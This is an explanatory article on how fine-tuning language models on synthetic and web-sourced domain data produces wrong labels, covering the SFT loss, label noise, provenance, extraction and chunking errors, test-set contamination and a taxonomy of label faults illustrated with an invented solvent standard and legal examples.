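# Fine-tuning language models on synthetic and web-sourced domain data: hallucination, label noise and provenance

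## Supervised fine-tuning and what makes a training answer good

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next token, given the text so far, and usually picks one of the more likely ones. General models can discuss nearly any subject, but an engineering firm or a public agency often wants a model that correctly answers questions in a narrower area, such as building codes or tax law. One common way to build such a model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training an existing model further on questions paired with answers so that it learns to reproduce those answers.

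Specialists can write the training answers, but often another language model writes them from standards, manuals, statutes or web pages because that is faster and cheaper. The specialised model then learns to imitate text that nobody may have read closely. How much this matters depends on which of several quite different faults the answers have.

### The base model and the loss

Before training a language model on a domain such as tax law, developers pre-train it on an enormous body of text. They adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The model also learns grammar and many facts in the process. The result is called a base model. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe such models as "completion machines". A base model may respond to a question with more questions,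 since lists of questions are common on the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on pairs of instructions and responses so that it answers instead.

For domain work, it is useful to define "base model" broadly, as the model before the fine-tuning in question. A team that fine-tunes a finished assistant on fire regulations, for example, will call that assistant its base model.

A training pair consists of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, which is a sequence of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. For one pair, SFT adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

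$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $t$, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in the training answer. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the version for a whole dataset, which adds up the terms from all pairs and divides by the total number of answer tokens, so that every token carries the same weight. Pre-training uses the same loss at a much larger scale, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out. Less resource-intensive variants of fine-tuning change which parameters are trained but can keep the same loss. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them.

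Suppose a prompt asks for a solvent's exposure limit, and the training answer is "20 ppm" (parts per million). If the model gives the token "20" a probability of 0.02, that token adds $-\ln 0.02$, or about 3.9, to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the token adds only about 0.1. The push toward the token also weakens as its probability rises. The model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of the training answer's token is $p - 1$, where $p$ is that token's probability, so the push has size 0.98 at a probability of 0.02 and 0.1 at a probability of 0.9.

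Now suppose the true limit is 50 and the training answer is a mistake. The calculation is still the same, with a loss of 3.9 and a push of 0.98.

The formula contains only the prompt, the answer and the model's own probabilities. It has no term for whether the answer is true, and it includes the document behind the answer only if someone pastes that document into the prompt. What the model already knows enters only through $p$, and the effect may be unwanted, because the lower the model's probability for an answer, the harder training pushes the model to give it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) criticized this kind of objective early on for not distinguishing between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym. A model that puts "exceed" where the training answer has "surpass" can incur as much loss as one that puts the wrong number.

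Another difficulty is that each factual training pair carries two intertwined signals, as *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) describes. The pair teaches the model how to answer (the tone, length and degree of confidence), and it also requires the model to produce particular claims. A team that wants only a terse regulatory style therefore trains the model on the claims as well.

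SFT is easy to confuse with continued pre-training and retrieval. Continued pre-training runs the next-token loss over the field's raw documents, usually a much larger body of text, and needs no questions or answers. Retrieval leaves the parameters unchanged and uses software to look up relevant passages when a user asks something and add them to the prompt. If a limit changes, a team using retrieval can replace the document, whereas a team using SFT has to find the old answers in its data and train again. Becker and colleagues regard both alternatives as better suited than SFT to adding new facts, because a model needs a lot of evidence to learn a factual association reliably and the SFT stage is comparatively small.

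### Labels, noise and provenance

In machine learning, the answer that a model is trained to imitate is called a label. The term comes from classification, where a label is a class name such as "spam". In SFT, the label may be a single number or several paragraphs of advice.

Label noise means wrong labels in a dataset. Its effect depends heavily on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern. Suppose a question about a limit occurs a hundred times in the data. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions of the labels. If eighty labels give the right limit and the other twenty each give a different wrong one, the right limit gets a probability of 0.8 and each wrong one gets 0.01. If all twenty wrong labels give the same outdated limit, that limit gets 0.2. If all hundred labels come from the same outdated document, the wrong limit gets a probability of 1.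 This example is idealised, since real datasets rarely repeat a question so neatly, but it shows that an error rate such as "five per cent of the labels are wrong" leaves out important information about whether the errors follow a pattern.

Synthetic data are training examples written by a model, called the generator model. The generator may write an answer with or without a source passage, meaning a piece of a standard, manual or web page to base it on. Han and colleagues describe the usual method as pairing each prompt in a set with whatever the stronger "teacher" model returns, and they include no step for checking the answer.

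Provenance is the record of where an example came from, which edition it was taken from, what terms apply to it and how it has been changed. Many labels have no such record, though all of them have an origin.

### What counts as a hallucination

In ordinary use, a hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a model. In older work on summarising and translating text, the word meant output that was nonsensical or departed from the source, whether or not it was true. Huang and colleagues include both kinds but separate them. A model's claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone is a factuality hallucination. It is a faithfulness hallucination if a model is given a passage that places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region and its summary moves the origin to the mountains of central Africa. Faithfulness does not depend on truth, since a summary can be faithful to a passage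 that is wrong.

Some of the most informative studies of fine-tuning define hallucination more narrowly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) counts only incorrect answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. This measures the damage done by fine-tuning, but it leaves out false answers to questions the model could never answer. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right before fine-tuning. Afterwards it answers all 100, getting 6 of those 60 wrong and 4 of the other 40 right. It now hallucinates on 42 of 100 questions if every false answer counts, but on 6 of 60 by the narrower measure. Comparing hallucination rates across papers without checking how each defines the term is therefore misleading.

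Benchmarks of finished models use another denominator. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model failed to get right, so a model can lower its rate by admitting that it doesn't know. Leading models in late 2026 still guess when they lack a fact, but at very different rates. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, and both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 50%. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, so its 11% rate means that it answered roughly 5% of the whole test wrongly.

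### Four properties of a label

People who call a training label good may mean any of four things, so defining "wrong" as "false", as we have mostly done so far, is too coarse for labels.

A label is accurate if it is true. A label that states a rule must match the rule in force where and when people will use the model. A label is supported if it follows from its source passage, whether or not the passage is right. It is known if the base model already gives it when prompted. It is traceable if someone can follow it back to the passage, the edition and the terms of use.

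Of the four, "known" most needs a test procedure, since nobody can read a model's knowledge directly from its parameters. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) prompted the base model with each question ten times, using a different random set of four worked examples each time. For each prompt they collected the model's most likely answer and sixteen randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question. They counted a fact as unknown only if none of the 170 was correct. The model's most likely answer to who founded Science of Mind was always Ernest Holmes. Its answers to where Benedict is located included Louisiana, Texas and Washington, but never the recorded answer, Hubbard County. By this test, 36% of the facts in their question set were unknown to the model.

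Models know facts to varying degrees, so researchers have to choose a cut-off for calling a fact known. Becker and colleagues choose a stricter one than Gekhman and colleagues. They write five differently phrased questions for each claim and sample two answers to each. They count the claim as known if at least two questions produce an answer that implies it and no more than two produce an answer that contradicts it. A fact that the model produces once in 170 tries would count as known to Gekhman and colleagues but would very likely fail this test.

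An answer can easily have some of the four properties without the others. The examples below are invented, as is the standard they refer to, which governs solvent vapour in workshops. Its 2014 edition sets a limit of 50 ppm. The 2025 edition replaces that limit with 20 ppm in clause 6, while clause 7 covers only how to take the measurement.

A generator model receives the 2014 edition and writes "The limit is 50 ppm." The label copies the passage faithfully, so it is supported, and it is also traceable if the dataset records the edition. But it is no longer accurate, and checking it against the passage will not reveal the error because the two match.

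Another label reads "The limit is 20 ppm" and cites clause 7. The label is accurate but not supported, because clause 7 contains no limit. The generator model may have reproduced the number from its training data. The number is correct here, but the citation gives no reason to trust other numbers produced the same way.

Suppose next that the label correctly gives 20 ppm and cites clause 6, but the base model's pre-training text ends in 2024 and does not contain this fact. The label is accurate, supported and traceable, but it may still not be an ideal training example, because training on many facts that are new to the model can have drawbacks even when every one of them is correct.

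The opposite mismatch, a false label that agrees with what the base model has already learned, gets less attention. People on web forums have repeated for years that workshops with open doors are exempt from the limit. No edition has ever contained this exemption, but the base model answers that it exists however the question is phrased. Becker and colleagues make the general point that a base model's stored knowledge can include false claims, so a filter that keeps only familiar claims will let through a label that repeats the exemption.

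Finally, a spreadsheet row gives 20 ppm with no source. The value is correct today, but when the standard changes again, nobody will be able to tell which edition it came from or find the other rows that share its origin. Even a label that has a complete source record and matches its source can be wrong, for example if the source is a hobbyist's page that misprints 20 ppm as 200.

A long answer can contain several of these mismatches, so researchers split answers into atomic claims, single statements that can be checked separately. Becker and colleagues did this for 3,468 crowd-written answers from a public instruction dataset. They found that a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, could consistently recall 79.4% of the claims that required stored knowledge. About a fifth were unknown by their test, and judging each answer as a whole would have hidden these because they were mixed in with claims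 the model could recall.

These properties can change after the dataset is finished. An accurate label can become inaccurate when a new edition takes effect, a known label can become unknown when the team switches to a different base model, and a traceable label can become untraceable when a web page disappears. Support is more stable because it depends only on the label and the passage. But checking support requires the passage, which a checker may not be able to find if the label is untraceable.

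## How standards and web pages become labelled examples

To turn standards and web pages into training pairs, a team has to collect the documents, extract their text, split it into passages, have questions and answers written, filter the results and set some aside for testing. Each step can lose information that a correct answer depends on.

In the 2025 edition of the invented solvent standard, clause 3 defines a workshop as an indoor space where people use solvents for more than ten hours a week. Under clause 6.1, the vapour concentration in a workshop "shall not exceed 20 ppm", averaged over eight hours. Clause 6.2 makes an exception for spray booths, whose limits are listed in a table by booth type. Under clause 6.3, employers "should" keep their readings for five years. Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a label that swaps the two words changes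 the rule.

### Who writes the labels

A team can get labels from people, from existing records or from a model. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) uses this division for the data behind PLLuM, a family of Polish language models that Poland's digital ministry funded. The training set has 38,106 pairs that people wrote, 33,789 that software converted from records such as dictionaries and annotated text collections, and 5,679 that models wrote. For the solvent standard, a safety engineer might write an answer about spray booths, a script might turn each row of an exposure-limit database into a question, and a generator model might read clause 6 and write both question and answer.

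Labels converted from existing records take little work to produce and are about as accurate as those records, but they are repetitive. Pęzik and colleagues took at most 1,000 pairs from any one resource by default, because large numbers of near-identical pairs would make the model less versatile in conversation. Writing pairs by hand is slow. For TechQA, a dataset of technical-support questions about IBM products, five professional annotators and a Linux administrator trained for two weeks before writing 1,400 pairs. In *Automatic Dataset Generation for Knowledge Intensive Question Answering Tasks* (2025), a small model, Mistral 7B, generated 55,179 pairs from 11,960 IBM support documents.

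In the PLLuM corpus, "human-written" can mean that a person composed the answer or only edited it. Some of the pairs counted as human-written are dialogues in which an early version of the model wrote the replies and annotators corrected them. Others come from public datasets, in which the team found many simplistic or wrong entries and had to repair them. For another part of the corpus, a model wrote questions about passages from Polish government web pages, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote answers that the team treated as the reference.

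### Why teams use web pages about a standard

A team working on a real equivalent of the solvent standard might not get as far as choosing an author, because it first needs text it is allowed to use. IEC and ISO, the two best-known international standards bodies, sell their standards directly or through national members, according to their user guide, *Copyright*.

ISO's *Terms and conditions of sale* allow a buyer to read a standard and apply it inside the business, but require a separate licence for "training, fine-tuning, or evaluating language models", for mining the text to create a dataset, and for prompting a model to summarise it. ISO also opts out of the EU copyright exception that would otherwise allow text and data mining. A single-user licence covers only the edition bought, so a buyer of the 2014 edition would have to pay again for the 2025 one.

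A team can use a consultant's free web page about the solvent standard without paying ISO's price or agreeing to its contract, although the page has its own copyright. The page is also easier to process because HTML marks headings and paragraphs, while a PDF typically stores little more than the position of each character. ISO's terms are evidence of an incentive to use such pages, but they don't establish anyone's motive, since none of the dataset builders discussed here says they chose their documents because of the paywall.

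A consultant's summary is convenient, but it may reduce a requirement to "keep solvent vapour below 20 ppm" and omit the eight-hour averaging period, the restriction to spray booths, the clause number and the edition. That sentence then becomes the source passage, and a label can match it perfectly without anyone noticing what the consultant left out.

Other teams use official documents that anyone can download, though a free download can still be under copyright. For a master's thesis at Imperial College London, *LLMs to Support a Domain Specific Knowledge Assistant*, Lovin (2025) built a dataset from the sustainability reporting standards of the IFRS Foundation, which sets international rules for company reports. Lovin says these standards are "not under copyright" but cites no licence or terms of use.

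### Extracting text and tables

Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial-Instruction*, started from 906 public Panasonic documents totalling 7,525 pages. They extracted the text with Dots.OCR, a model that transcribes images of pages. Extraction failed on 291 pages, and tables caused 236 of these failures. The team also deleted every image, because the data was for text-only models, and removed 370 pages that were empty, nearly empty or duplicates.

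Even a failure rate of under 4% can matter, because manufacturers use tables for much of what an engineer looks up. The count also covers only failures that the team detected. Bakhtiari and colleagues report that in documents consisting entirely of tables, the model did not correctly recover the cells and the relationships between them. If this happened to the table of spray-booth limits, the numbers 25, 40 and 60 might survive but be separated from their row headings. That would be worse than losing the page, because a generator model could still write a fluent question about the numbers.

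Formatting also carried meaning in the IFRS documents (72 files, 975 pages), which marked recent changes by striking out old text and underlining new text. Lovin found that neither ordinary PDF software nor character recognition could reliably separate the two. In the solvent standard, a revised clause with "50" struck out and "20" underlined would come out as "shall not exceed 50 20 ppm", with nothing to show which number is in force. Lovin therefore converted each page to an enlarged image and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that can read images, copy out only the current text.

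Reading pages as images can also introduce errors. Aqib, Hamza and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering*, used a small image-reading model, InternVL2.5 8B, on the National Building Code of Canada. They told it to copy a passage verbatim from each page, leaving out tables and figures. The sample they published, a passage about parking for people with disabilities, contains the phrase "Parking spaces sloping use by persons with physical disabilities" in a sentence that largely repeats the previous one. The model evidently ran two lines together. This passage went into the training set as the source text, so anyone checking the answer against it would be using a damaged copy.

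### Cutting the text into passages

Long documents often have to be split before they go to the generator model, and where the splits fall determines what context it has for each piece. If the solvent standard has a page break after clause 6.1, a generator given one page at a time will get the 20 ppm limit without the exception for spray booths. The definition of a workshop may also be missing, because it may be ten pages earlier. The generator could then write that any room where people use solvents has a limit of 20 ppm. This label would look right to a checker who has only the same page, but it is wrong for spray booths and for rooms where people use solvents for five hours a week.

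Aqib and colleagues worked this way, using one page per prompt. They also asked for exactly two question-and-answer pairs from every page, so a page with a dozen requirements yielded no more pairs than a page with two. Shorter documents can be given to the generator whole, which is safer. Lovin gave it the complete standard for an industry, or both standards when a question compared two industries. Fedora Copr, a software build service of the Fedora Linux project, also used whole files when it turned Fedora's packaging guidelines into training pairs.

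Retrieval tests give some evidence of how much the cuts matter. Lovin cut the IFRS standards in several ways and gave the small model Llama 3.1 8B the five passages that best matched each question. On multiple-choice questions that compared two industries, the model got 31% right with fixed pieces of 1,024 tokens, 53% with pieces of 512, and 69% when Lovin cut at the headings and kept every table whole. The samples were probably small, since several of the reported percentages, such as 80.65% and 38.71%, correspond to whole numbers out of 31. The gap between 31% and 69% is still hard to attribute to chance, and a simple explanation is that headings usually come where a thought ends, while cutting at a fixed token count can split a thought in two.

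### Prompting for questions and answers

Fedora Copr published its prompts in full. The main prompt requires the model to quote every answer verbatim from the document and use no outside knowledge. This is a good way to preserve "shall" and "should", and it makes answers easy to check by searching the source. But it doesn't preserve context. "The vapour concentration shall not exceed 20 ppm" would be an exact quotation from the solvent standard but the wrong answer to a question about spray booths.

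The same prompt rules out questions about a document's publication date or revision history, to keep the pairs on the subject matter. For a standard, however, the edition is part of the subject matter. A model trained on such pairs learns "20 ppm" without learning that the number dates from 2025. Fedora Copr stores the source file's path with every pair, which helps anyone who later audits the dataset but doesn't help the trained model unless someone puts the path into the training text.

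A generated question can also misstate a rule that the answer repeats correctly. The passage in the building-code sample offers "guidance" on parking spaces and uses "should" throughout. The generated answer keeps "should", but the question is "What are the requirements for parking spaces". A model trained on this pair learns to present recommendations when a user asks for requirements.

In Industrial-Instruction, part of the gap between label and source is deliberate. Bakhtiari and colleagues wanted their model to cope with retrieval software that sometimes finds the wrong page, so they wrote five prompts that differ in how the documents relate to the question. Two ask for questions that one or several documents answer outright, and two ask for questions to which the documents offer only clues. The last asks for a question that the document cannot help to answer, together with an "accurate,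 detailed, and comprehensive" answer, which the generator can draw only from what it learned in training. About a fifth of the dataset came from this last prompt. These items carry an associated Panasonic document like the others, but that document is not the source of the answer.

Lovin's thesis shows most clearly how much the wording of a prompt matters. When Lovin simply asked the model for questions, about a third of the multiple-choice items had more than one correct option, although the label named only one. Lovin then supplied sample questions and told the model to select a passage, write the question from it and only then write the options. With these changes, 92% of the items had a single best answer.

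### Filtering

For *KG2QA*, Luo, Wan and colleagues (2025) used the model DeepSeek V3 to extract 6,587 question-and-answer pairs from PDFs of 288 recommendations from ITU-T, the branch of the United Nations' telecommunications agency that writes technical standards. They mention no check on these pairs in their description of the dataset.

Lovin had a judge model grade each pair from 1 to 10 on faithfulness to the source, relevance and specificity. The average of 8.16 is the main figure for the dataset's quality, but one of the three grades rates how specific a question is, which has little to do with whether the answer is right. Scores also varied widely, with faithfulness at 9.40 for multiple-choice questions about one industry and 6.42 for free-text questions about two. The average covers all 1,179 original pairs, including 116 that Lovin later removed for lacking a single best answer,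 which left 1,063. Lovin read only some of the pairs, and an automatic rewrite of low-scoring ones was too expensive to run on the whole set.

The filters in Industrial-Instruction removed far more. Bakhtiari and colleagues had asked for multiple-choice questions in a fixed format. Their first filter kept items in which every option had an identifier, such as a letter, followed by some text. Another recovered items whose options were inside the question. About 10,000 items passed neither filter, including questions that listed only the letters A to E, with no text for the options. A last filter dropped several hundred more because the answer was not a list of letters. All of these filters checked only form, so an item with five well-formed options and the wrong one marked as correct would have passed.

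This matters for the study's comparison of two generator models. The team ran the same pipeline with Qwen3-30B, an open model hosted on the team's own hardware, and with Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model. It then fine-tuned the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on each dataset. It tested the results on questions held back from each dataset and on two outside tests: FailureSensorIQ, which covers industrial sensors and equipment faults, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge.

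| | Qwen3-30B as generator | Claude Opus 4.6 as generator |
|---|---|---|
| Items generated | 23,910 | 26,395 |
| Items removed by the format filters | 10,353 (43%) | 143 (0.5%) |
| Items left for training | 12,557 | 25,252 |
| Cost of generation | about $3.20 | about $330 |
| Held-back questions, before and after training | 28.5% → 42.0% | 40.9% → 56.4% |
| FailureSensorIQ, original wording | 34% → 27% | 34% → 49.6% |
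| MMLU | 72.13% → 70.87% | 72.13% → 72.08% |

Bakhtiari and colleagues call the Claude data much cleaner. Its format plainly is, but the removal rates don't measure accuracy, because no filter tested it. Claude cost about a hundred times as much in total but only about fifty times as much per usable item, because nearly all of its items passed the filters.

The later gains are harder to interpret because each version of the small model was tested on questions from its own generator, and the two sets differed in difficulty. Before training, the model scored 28.5% on one and 40.9% on the other. The team warns against comparing the gains directly. The Claude version also had twice as many training items, although the paper's abstract gives about 13,600 pairs for both datasets. Better labels, more labels or both could explain its lead.

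On FailureSensorIQ, which gives both versions the same questions, the Claude data looks much better on exact answers but worse on F1, a score that gives credit for partly correct answers. Averaged over all answers, F1 rose from 66% to 74% with the Qwen data and fell to 50.3% with the Claude data. The test is not fully independent, because both generators had imitated its questions when they wrote the training items. On reworded versions of the questions, the small model scored 0% both before training and after training on either dataset. The team attributes this to the model's sensitivity to rephrasing, but a score below chance could equally mean that the model's answers no longer came in the expected format.

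Giving the model retrieved pages at test time made almost no difference, although the held-back questions came from Panasonic documents and relevant pages should have helped. After training on the Qwen data, the model scored 42.0% with retrieved pages and 41.7% without them. The software may have retrieved the wrong pages, or much of the gain from training may have come from learning patterns in the generator's output, such as how often it marks two options as correct instead of one.

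### Test questions from the same pipeline

Dataset builders usually set aside part of their data as a test. This helps detect a model that has merely memorised its training pairs, but not errors that the pipeline makes in both the training and test data.

Suppose the extraction step read struck-out numbers as current ones throughout a large collection of standards, so that 10 out of 100 test questions have outdated answers. A model that knows every current rule scores 90. A model that learned the outdated numbers from the training half, which has the same fault, can score 100. Fine-tuning has made this second model worse but raised its test score. Random errors are less dangerous because a model cannot learn them from the training half, so they lower the scores of good and bad models by similar amounts.

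In KG2QA, DeepSeek V3 wrote the answers to both the 5,778 training questions and the 809 test questions. Luo and colleagues scored models by BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with the reference answer. After fine-tuning, a small Qwen model rose from 18.9 to 66.9. DeepSeek V3 scored only 37.5, even though it had written the reference answers. So the score depends on matching the particular wording and length of the dataset's answers as well as their content. Fine-tuning also cut the small model's time for the whole test from 5,301 seconds to 930, most likely because it had learned to write much shorter answers.

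The team later compared the fine-tuned model with and without a database of facts from the standards. They wanted a better measure than word overlap, so they had DeepSeek V3, which had also written the dataset, rate the answers, including their factual accuracy, given the reference answer. If DeepSeek had misread a table while writing the dataset, the error could have passed through training, testing and grading without an independent check.

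A simpler problem is careless splitting, which can put closely related questions in both the training and test sets. Fedora Copr had a model rephrase each question several times, kept the answer the same, and then shuffled all the pairs. A random split of this dataset will probably put versions of the same question in both sets. Bakhtiari and colleagues drew their 1,000 test items at random from the generated ones, so questions about the same page can also end up in both. Lovin fine-tuned a model on the IFRS multiple-choice pairs and tested it on questions from the same dataset, and the account of the fine-tuning mentions no separate test portion. Without retrieval, the model's accuracy rose from 46% to 49% on questions about one industry and from 48% to 52% on questions about two, which is a surprisingly small gain if the test did reuse training questions.

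Splitting the data by document instead of by question would solve the problem of near-duplicates. The shared errors would remain, because the same software and generator would still have processed both halves. Detecting those errors requires test answers from a different source.

In the TechQA experiment, reported in *Automatic Dataset Generation for Knowledge Intensive Question Answering Tasks*, every model was tested on TechQA's human-made test questions, whether it had trained on TechQA's human-made training pairs or on the 55,179 generated ones. When models received the right support document, training on the human-made pairs generally brought their answers closest to the reference answers, even though there were far fewer of these pairs. Without the document, the generated pairs did better in most settings, perhaps because they covered far more of IBM's documentation. A test set drawn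 from the generated pairs could easily have hidden the advantage of the human-made ones, since it would have given models higher scores for answering the way Mistral does.

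## The kinds of wrong label

A wrong label can come from an error by the generator model, a faulty source or a badly posed question, and each needs a different fix. The table sorts wrong labels by cause, and its last column shows which kinds a comparison with the source passage can miss.

| Kind | What is wrong | Does the label follow from its passage? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | The generator added a claim on a point that the passage does not cover | No |
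| Misreading | The passage covers the point, and the label contradicts it | No |
| Copied error | The passage itself is false, and the label repeats it | Yes |
| Earlier edition | The rule was right once but does not govern the date in question | Yes, if the passage comes from that edition |
| Lost condition or jurisdiction | The answer holds for some cases or places, and the label applies it to others | Only if the passage also lacks the condition |
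| Overstated force | The label turns a recommendation into a requirement | No |
| Ambiguous question | Several answers are defensible, and the label gives one as the only answer | Often |

The closest published classification covers legal answers. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, argue that a legal claim is reliable only if the authority behind it exists, supports the claim, applies in the jurisdiction, is current on the relevant date and has the legal status the answer gives it. An answer or a label can fail on several of these points at once.

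### Invented content and misreadings

Inventing and misreading are hard to tell apart when a passage mentions something without explaining it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists checked a model's answers about their own papers. The model expanded the "BVI" in "BVI noise" as "boundary value problem" instead of "blade vortex interaction", and based a whole explanation on the mistake.

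The team counts this as an invented term. By the definitions above, it is an invention only if the passages given to the generator never spelled out the abbreviation, which suggests that the team should use longer passages. If the passages did spell it out, it is a misreading, which suggests that the team should use a better generator.

Experts are much better at noticing misreadings than made-up citation details. Ten more scientists read answers about their own papers without guidance. All ten pointed out misinterpretations, but only one pointed out made-up citation details, such as authors or page numbers. Eight found such details once they had a list of errors to look for. The answers came from Mixtral 8x7B, an old and fairly weak model, so its error rate is weak evidence about current generators. But the scientists' failure to notice made-up details doesn't depend on the model's age,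 and reviewers of training labels may well miss them too.

### Errors copied from the source

An official text can be wrong when it is first published. The French version of Directive 2002/15/EC, an EU law on working time in road transport, required employers to keep records for at least one year. A later correction changed this to two years. The EU publishes such corrections separately and leaves the original unchanged.

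In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched EurlexResources, a public dataset of EU law for training models, for errors of this kind. Of the 2,082 corrected errors that the search could test, 1,989 (95.5%) remained uncorrected in the dataset. In a random sample of 100, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Excluding the scope errors, which are the most debatable, leaves 20. These counts of serious errors are rough because an AI model did nearly all the reading and classifying, and a law student checked only the examples.

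A reader can find the mistake in a label with the one-year rule only by checking the label against the separate correction, or a version of the law that includes it, and not by tracing the label back to the official publication.

Models also have difficulty telling a corrected passage from the original. Gracia showed five models both passages side by side for 59 such errors and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, which is about chance. When each passage carried its date and a tag identified the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. Dataset builders could therefore probably prevent many copied errors by giving the generator the correction notices along with the text.

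### Answers from an earlier edition

A superseded rule was once correct, unlike a misprint, which is wrong on every date. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) built a set of questions about German statutes whose answers depend on the date. In one of them, a landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025, and the tenant objects by email ten days later, citing hardship. The landlord rejects the objection because it is not a letter signed by hand.

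Section 574b of the German Civil Code used to require such objections in written form, which means with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025 it has required only text form, which an email satisfies, so the tenant's objection is valid. In February 2024, the landlord would have been right.

The correct answer to "Can a tenant object by email?" changed from "no" to "yes" on 1 January 2025, making earlier "no" labels false.

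The law that applies is often the law in force when the events happened, which may be years before anyone asks the question. In another of the questions, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver on 3 March 2017, deliberately without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful, but a legal change that took effect on 24 August 2017 would have made it lawful. A third question concerns an auditor whose negligence in March 2020 cost a company €1.2 million. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, while the current cap of €1.5 million would allow the company to recover everything.

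Deleting every label based on a superseded rule would remove correct answers to questions about the period when that rule applied. It is safer to record in each label the period for which its answer holds.

Germany has no authoritative, machine-readable public database of past versions of its statutes, so Prior and colleagues took the versions from buzer.de, a private website. For the single-provision questions, software picked a provision that had changed, and a model judged whether the change affected matters such as rights, duties or deadlines. If it did, the model wrote a case, dated it so that the answer depended on which version applied, and wrote the answer. Gemini 3 Pro Preview generated all the question-answer pairs. The pairs formed a test set, but teams make training sets in much the same way.

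Legal reviewers then read every pair, a step that many training sets lack. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer accepted 312 of the 697 pairs, or 45%. They had four main grounds for rejecting the others:

- The change in the statute was only editorial.
- The question was really several independent questions.
- The outcome was the same under either version of the law.
- The answer contained legal errors.

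Only the last ground is about legal error. Prior and colleagues do not say how many pairs were rejected on each ground, so the 55% that the reviewers rejected is not an error rate. A case with the same outcome under both versions cannot test whether a model picks the right version, but it could still be a good training example. The rejections do show a weakness in the generation step, because some editorial changes got through even though the prompt asked the model to exclude them.

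Models that answer from memory are especially likely to give superseded rules. On 115 questions about rule changes made after its training data ended, ChatGPT-5.1 got full marks for the outcome on 40% but never for its reasoning. Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, so some of the 40% must be luck. In another run, software gave the model the relevant provisions, including only versions in force on the date of the facts, and its score for outcomes rose to 83%. A generator model that writes labels from memory could likewise reach the right conclusion from a superseded rule.

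Old labels are hard to update in bulk. After China's Civil Code took effect, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)*, used a dictionary to replace old legal terms with new ones in training data for a Chinese legal model. This updates the vocabulary but doesn't check whether the rule behind a term has changed. In the invented solvent standard, replacing 50 ppm with 20 ppm in every label would correct the answers about today's workshops but make correct answers about readings taken in 2019 wrong. Reference answers in public tests also go out of date, and *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that this can cause correct model answers to be marked wrong.

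### Lost conditions and wrong jurisdictions

Taranukhin and Shwartz describe a user who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure sets a 30-day deadline, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An answer of "30 days" that cites the first rule is therefore wrong, although the source is real and on the right subject, and the answer would be correct if the opponent were a private company.

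Even a careful check of atomic claims can miss this error. The rule exists and gives 30 days, so both claims pass. The mistake is applying the rule to this user, and a checker will see it only by reading the answer together with the facts in the question.

Answers are particularly easy to separate from the jurisdiction they apply to, because the same question can have a different answer in every state. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked two models for three income limits in Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Feng asked for each limit twice in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, a total of 153 items. GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current limit both times on 25 items, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 10. Someone who saw only the wrong number might think the model had made it up.

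An outdated answer can just as easily look like one from the wrong jurisdiction. Claude gave 41% of the federal poverty level as Oklahoma's limit for parents, which is Iowa's current figure but was also Oklahoma's in 2018. Feng classed such cases as outdated answers. If every match with another state had counted as a wrong jurisdiction, the totals would have been 47 and 37 instead of 25 and 10. A team therefore needs the full history of each rule to tell whether its generator confuses places or dates. Even then, a match doesn't prove where the model got the number.

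### Recommendations reported as requirements

A label can overstate how binding its source is. Clause 6.3 of the solvent standard only recommends that employers keep their readings for five years, so a label that says they must do so is wrong, even though it has the right action and period. Taranukhin and Shwartz find the same fault in legal answers that present a dissenting opinion or a commentary as binding law.

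The classification becomes harder if a government makes the standard's recommendations compulsory by regulation. "Employers must keep their readings for five years" is then true in that country, but clause 6.3 alone still does not support it. The label needs to cite the regulation as a second source and name the country, or it will mislead employers elsewhere.

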